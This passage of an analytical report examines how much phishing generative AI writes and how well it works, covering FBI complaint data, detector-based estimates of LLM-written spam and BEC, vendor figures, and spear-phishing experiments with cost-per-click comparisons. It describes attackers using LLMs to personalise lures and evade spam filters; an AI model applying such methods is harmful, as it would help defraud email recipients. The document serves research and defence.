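Phishers began putting links in QR codes, which traditional email filters can miss. Scanning a code also moves the victim from a work computer to a phone. Microsoft's weekly counts showed that the use of QR codes in phishing can rise and fall sharply within months. A security company that learns to read these codes will also start counting emails it previously missed.

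Phishers also benefit from using the same hosting and email services as legitimate businesses, because filters can't block those services outright. Cloudflare, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hosted 55% of the phishing sites in APWG's breakdown for the second quarter of 2026. In June, one attacker used Amazon's bulk email service to reach more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Microsoft found that the attacker had used an ordinary Python script to insert names and other details into each message, so personalising email on this scale doesn't require an LLM.

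Most of this evidence comes from 2025 and 2026, so it can't explain SlashNext's count in 2023. But it shows that a particular kind of phishing can multiply or collapse within months for reasons other than AI. These causes can also combine with AI, for example when the seller of a phishing kit adds an LLM to it.

### The FBI's AI category

The FBI first reported AI-related crime as a separate category in its report for 2025, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI received 22,364 complaints with AI-related information, involving losses of about $893 million. The complaints cover all kinds of fraud, including fake celebrity endorsements and cloned voices. Investment scams accounted for $632 million, or 71% of the losses.

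Only 803 of these complaints were about phishing or spoofing (about 0.4% of all phishing complaints) and 135 about BEC (about 0.5% of all BEC complaints). The true shares could be far higher, because a complaint is counted only if it mentions AI, and victims usually can't tell whether an LLM wrote an email. The FBI concluded from the investment figures that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The breakdown by type of crime adds up to about 13,500 complaints, which leaves some 8,900 unassigned. With no earlier year for comparison, the figures can't show whether AI-related crime grew, let alone how much of it would not have happened without AI.

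### How one could measure AI's effect

Measuring how much phishing grew because of generative AI requires estimating how much there would have been without it. Nobody can observe that amount, and knowing how many phishing emails AI wrote isn't enough to work it out.

Suppose phishing rises from 100,000 emails a month to 300,000, and senders use LLMs to write 150,000 of the 300,000. If they would have written 100,000 of those without LLMs, AI added only 50,000 emails. Half of the emails are then AI-written, but AI caused only a quarter of the rise.

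A security company could measure how much phishing had grown by using one version of its software to rescan several years of stored email from a fixed group of mailboxes. New customers and better detection would not affect the result.

To separate AI from other causes, researchers would need to compare places or groups that LLMs affected to different degrees. They could, for example, compare languages. If poor writing had been limiting phishing, then after ChatGPT's release phishing should have grown most in languages that few phishers write well. They would have to allow for earlier trends, since Proofpoint's survey found that attempted BEC had already become more common in several European countries in 2022, by up to 13 percentage points.

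An interruption could provide more direct evidence, as it did for Tycoon2FA. If an AI company closed a phishing group's accounts and the group sent fewer emails while still using the same kit and hosting, the drop would indicate how much the LLM had added. The measurement would have to be quick, because the group could switch to another model.

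## How much malicious email AI writes, and how well it works

The best estimate of AI's share comes from a large collection of malicious emails in which LLMs wrote at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise (BEC) attacks by April 2025. In experiments, LLM-personalised emails got more clicks than generic ones. But in the largest experiment, emails that an expert personalised by hand got more than twice as many clicks as the LLM's.

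### Counting AI-written emails

The 51% and 14% figures come from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email-security company Barracuda, examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

Nobody can look up whether a person or an LLM wrote these emails, so the researchers used three AI-text detectors to estimate it. Many detectors measure how predictable each word is and how much the sentences vary, according to the security company LevelBlue. LLM text tends to be more predictable and uniform than human writing.

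Some people also write predictable, uniform prose, so a detector will sometimes flag their work as AI-written. The detector's false positive rate is the fraction of human-written texts it mislabels this way. To measure this, Hao and colleagues ran the detectors on emails from before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written. They also generated a varied set of emails with LLMs to test how well the detectors recognised AI-written text.

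All three detectors showed a steady rise in AI-written email after ChatGPT's release, especially in spam. Hao and colleagues took their published figures from the most precise detector and called them conservative. A detector that rarely raises false alarms usually misses more AI-written text, so the true shares could be higher.

The 51% figure is for spam, which includes unwanted advertising as well as fraud, so it doesn't measure AI's share of phishing. The 14% figure is more relevant here, but it doesn't cover credential phishing. A TechRadar Pro headline misreported the 51% as "Almost All of Your Junk Mail".

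Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* reports that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human-written ones, but were no more urgent. Hao concluded that attackers were improving the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies" (quoted in Wang (2025), *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

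Some of the spam emails were reworded versions of one another. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which marketers send different versions of a message to see which gets the best response. But the emails don't show whether anyone compared the results. Attackers may have varied the wording because filters can recognise repeated text. Hao named evading spam filters as one of attackers' main uses of AI in an interview with Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*.

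These estimates make it hard to attribute most of SlashNext's 1,265% rise to AI. If AI-written emails had accounted for all of it, they would have made up 12.65 of every 13.65 phishing emails, or 93%, by the third quarter of 2023. A year and a half later, Hao and colleagues could attribute only 14% of BEC to LLMs, and BEC made up most of the phishing SlashNext detected. The 14% is a minimum and the two companies have different customers, but those differences would have to be enormous to explain the difference between 14% and 93%. AI could also increase the number of phishing emails without writing them, for instance by helping criminals to program tools that send them, but SlashNext's argument was about text.

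### From flagged emails to an estimate

The share of emails that a detector flags is not the share that AI wrote. Suppose AI wrote a share s of the emails, the detector recognises a fraction d of those (its detection rate), and its false positive rate is p. It will then flag:

flagged share = s × d + (1 − s) × p

Solving for s gives the corrected estimate:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

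Suppose a detector flags 14% of BEC emails and catches 80% of the AI-written ones. The error rates in this example are invented, not those of Hao and colleagues. If the detector also wrongly flags 2% of human-written emails, the true share of AI-written emails is 0.12 / 0.78, or about 15%. If it wrongly flags 10%, the true share is 0.04 / 0.70, or about 6%. People wrote most of the emails in this example, so even a modest error rate on their writing produces a large part of the flags.

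The spam estimate depends much less on the detector's false positive rate. If the same detector flagged 51% of spam emails, the corrected share would be 63% with a 2% false positive rate and 59% with a 10% one. The finding that LLMs write about half of spam or more is therefore more reliable than the exact figure for BEC.

Using old emails to measure false positives also assumes that human writing hasn't changed since. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it, and a scammer's new template may look more machine-made than the last one. If the false positive rate in the example had risen from 2% to 10% without the researchers noticing, they would report 15% when the true figure was 6%.

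Short messages are another difficulty, since a generic BEC opener like "Are you at your desk?" gives a detector only five words to measure.

Detection will probably get harder as LLMs improve. Sublime Security's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* cites a 2024 theoretical result by Sadasivan and colleagues that the best possible detector gets worse as LLM text gets closer to human text. The detection rate and the false positive rate then move closer together, so small errors have a larger effect on the formula's estimate. An error of one percentage point in the false positive rate changes the estimate by about one point when the two rates are 78 points apart, as in the first example, but by about nine points when they are 10 points apart.

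### Why security companies' estimates differ

Security companies' estimates of AI's share of malicious email range from a few percent to more than 80%. The highest comes from KnowBe4, which sells security training, and the lowest comes from its competitor Hoxhunt. The email-security company VIPRE reported a figure in between. Mimecast's *How ChatGPT Upended Email* (2024), since updated with data up to March 2025, measured AI use in email generally.

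| Source | Estimate | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowBe4 | About 83% | Phishing emails showing "some use of AI" | 2025 |
| Hao and colleagues | At least 51% | Spam that Barracuda detected | April 2025 |
| VIPRE | About 40% | BEC emails | 2024 |
| Hao and colleagues | At least 14% | BEC emails that Barracuda detected | April 2025 |
| Mimecast | Up to 10% | Harmless and malicious emails together | Highest month, January 2022 to March 2025 |
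| Hoxhunt | A few percent | Phishing emails that had passed filters | 2024 |

KnowBe4's phrase "some use of AI" can cover much more than the text of an email. Its *What AI Can't Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* treats emoji and a dark-mode design as signs that an LLM generated a fake Google Cloud bill. KnowBe4 also found long comments in the code of the fake sign-in page, some in Chinese, explaining how the attack avoided automated scanners. The comments are fairly good evidence that an LLM wrote the code, but emoji are much weaker evidence because people used them long before ChatGPT. If the 83% counts signs like these, it could include emails in which a person wrote every word.

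VIPRE's 40% and Hao and colleagues' 14% are both estimates for BEC, so a difference in definition is less likely to explain the gap. VIPRE's customers may have received more AI-written email, or its detector may have been less accurate. If the true share was 14% and the detector caught 80% of AI-written emails, it would have had to wrongly flag a third of the human-written ones to reach 40%.

Hoxhunt looked at emails that had got past filters. If LLMs were very good at evading filters, AI-written emails should be especially common in that group. The low figure is some evidence that LLMs don't give attackers a large advantage in evading filters, although it is for 2024 and AI use was still growing.

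Mimecast's 10% figure is the least informative about criminals' use of AI. The company ran its detector on a sample of 2,000 emails a month without separating harmless from malicious ones, and Sublime Security points out that most AI-generated content in email is harmless. The 10% is also the peak, not an average.

### How "54% against 12%" became AI against humans

The most widely repeated figures on how well AI-written phishing works come from a small experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25. They measured the click rate, the fraction of recipients who clicked the link in the email.

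The control group received an ordinary scam email, which the researchers toned down until email programs stopped blocking it, and 12% clicked. Human experts wrote a single email for the second group, an invitation to apply for research positions, and 54% clicked. For the third group, an AI system researched each person online and wrote an individual email without human help, and 54% clicked. The fourth group received emails from the same system, but people could correct its work, and 56% clicked. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates.

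The AI emails and the experts' email both reached 54%, far above the generic scam's 12%. That gap shows the advantage of a well-targeted email over a poor one, but it isn't evidence that AI writes better phishing emails than human experts do.

That result is missing from Microsoft's Digital Defense Report for 2025. Microsoft wrote that AI-automated phishing emails had a click rate of 54%, against 12% for "standard attempts", and called this a 4.5-fold increase. The figures almost certainly come from Heiding and colleagues, since both click rates match, as does a claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. "Standard attempts" is a fair name for the control email, but without the experts' 54%, readers will naturally assume that 12% is the click rate for human-written phishing.

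News coverage made that assumption explicit. PC Gamer's headline said people were falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5 times more often than human ones, and Paubox's *Microsoft* article described the 12% as the rate for emails "written manually". Microsoft added to the confusion by calling AI-driven phishing "three times more effective than traditional campaigns" on a summary page for the report.

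The experiment is too small to show that AI and human experts are equally good. With about 25 people in a group, each person counts for four percentage points, and the true difference between the two could be more than 25 points in either direction. Heiding and colleagues chose the sample size assuming a large effect, so it was enough to distinguish 54% from 12%, but not to rule out a moderate difference between the AI and expert emails.

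The way participants were recruited may also have contributed to the high click rates. They had signed up for a study that promised "targeted marketing emails" and had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field. Criminals' targets usually haven't done either. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 participants claimed their reward within a week or clicked a phishing link, so some of the others may never have seen the email.

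*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment with 112 participants, found click rates of up to 44% for emails from GPT-4 and up to 79% for emails that people wrote using psychological techniques. Heiding and colleagues interpret the change by 2024 as evidence that AI had caught up. Better models may well explain part of the change, but the 2024 system also researched each target individually, while the experts it was compared with had to write one email for everybody.

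### A larger test of personalised emails

For the 2026 USENIX Security paper *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested about 7,700 employees of a German university. They compared personalised and generic emails, with human and LLM versions of each. The LLM personalised its emails using public information that a web search found for each address.

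| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by an LLM | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by an LLM | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for the LLM-personalised emails, as a share of all emails sent rather than of those delivered. They conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. Having an LLM write the generic email made little difference, but this compares only two messages, a survey invitation written by the LLM and a password-reset email based on earlier training exercises.

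The near-tripling probably overstates the effect of personalisation. Everyone who got a personalised email had public information online, but most people who got a generic one did not. People without public information seem to have been less likely to click on anything, perhaps because more of their accounts were inactive. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, and they clicked more often than other recipients of generic emails, at rates of 3.3% to 7.6% depending on the email and how much information there was. Compared with their average of about 6%, personalisation raised the click rate about 1.8-fold, which is still a clear increase.

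More information about a person didn't make the LLM's emails more effective. The click rate was 12.7% among people with the least public information and 6.3% among those with the most. In the second group, generic emails did almost as well. Czybik and colleagues found that the LLM tended to paraphrase long profiles and drift from the details, which made the emails less personal.

The human expert had the same information and only seven minutes for each email, but got more than twice the LLM's click rate. With 99 emails delivered, the expert's true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 34%, and even the bottom of that range is well above 10.4%. The researchers used fairly small LLMs that they could run on their own hardware, whereas Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model at the time. A stronger model might do better.

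Czybik and colleagues consider their click rates a lower bound, partly because the university had warned employees that a phishing exercise was coming. But the university had also set its spam filter to let the emails through. This exemption probably made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 attack emails in the researchers' test.

Clicks also don't show how many people handed over a password. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024) measured this at another university, where about 10% of recipients entered their login details in one experiment with LLM-written emails. Czybik and colleagues summarise the study as showing that LLM-written emails can match human-written ones.

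The strongest reason to expect more AI-written spear phishing is its low cost. The LLM emails cost about $0.03 each, and one graphics processor produced one every 45 seconds. At a click rate of 10.4%, each click cost about 30 cents. If the expert's time cost $30 an hour, a wage chosen here for illustration, each click on the hand-written emails would have cost about $15. An attacker who needs to deceive one particular executive may still prefer the expert, but one who needs a click from any employee of a large organisation would do better with the LLM.

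Most phishers, however, send generic emails, which cost almost nothing per recipient. Personalising 1,000 emails would cost them about $30 and bring roughly 45 more clicks, or 67 cents for each extra click. That would be worthwhile if even a small fraction of clicks led to a theft. Criminals might then send more email, but they could also make more money from the same number of messages. Heiding and colleagues' 50-fold increase in profit likewise comes from an economic model of large campaigns, not from criminals' accounts.
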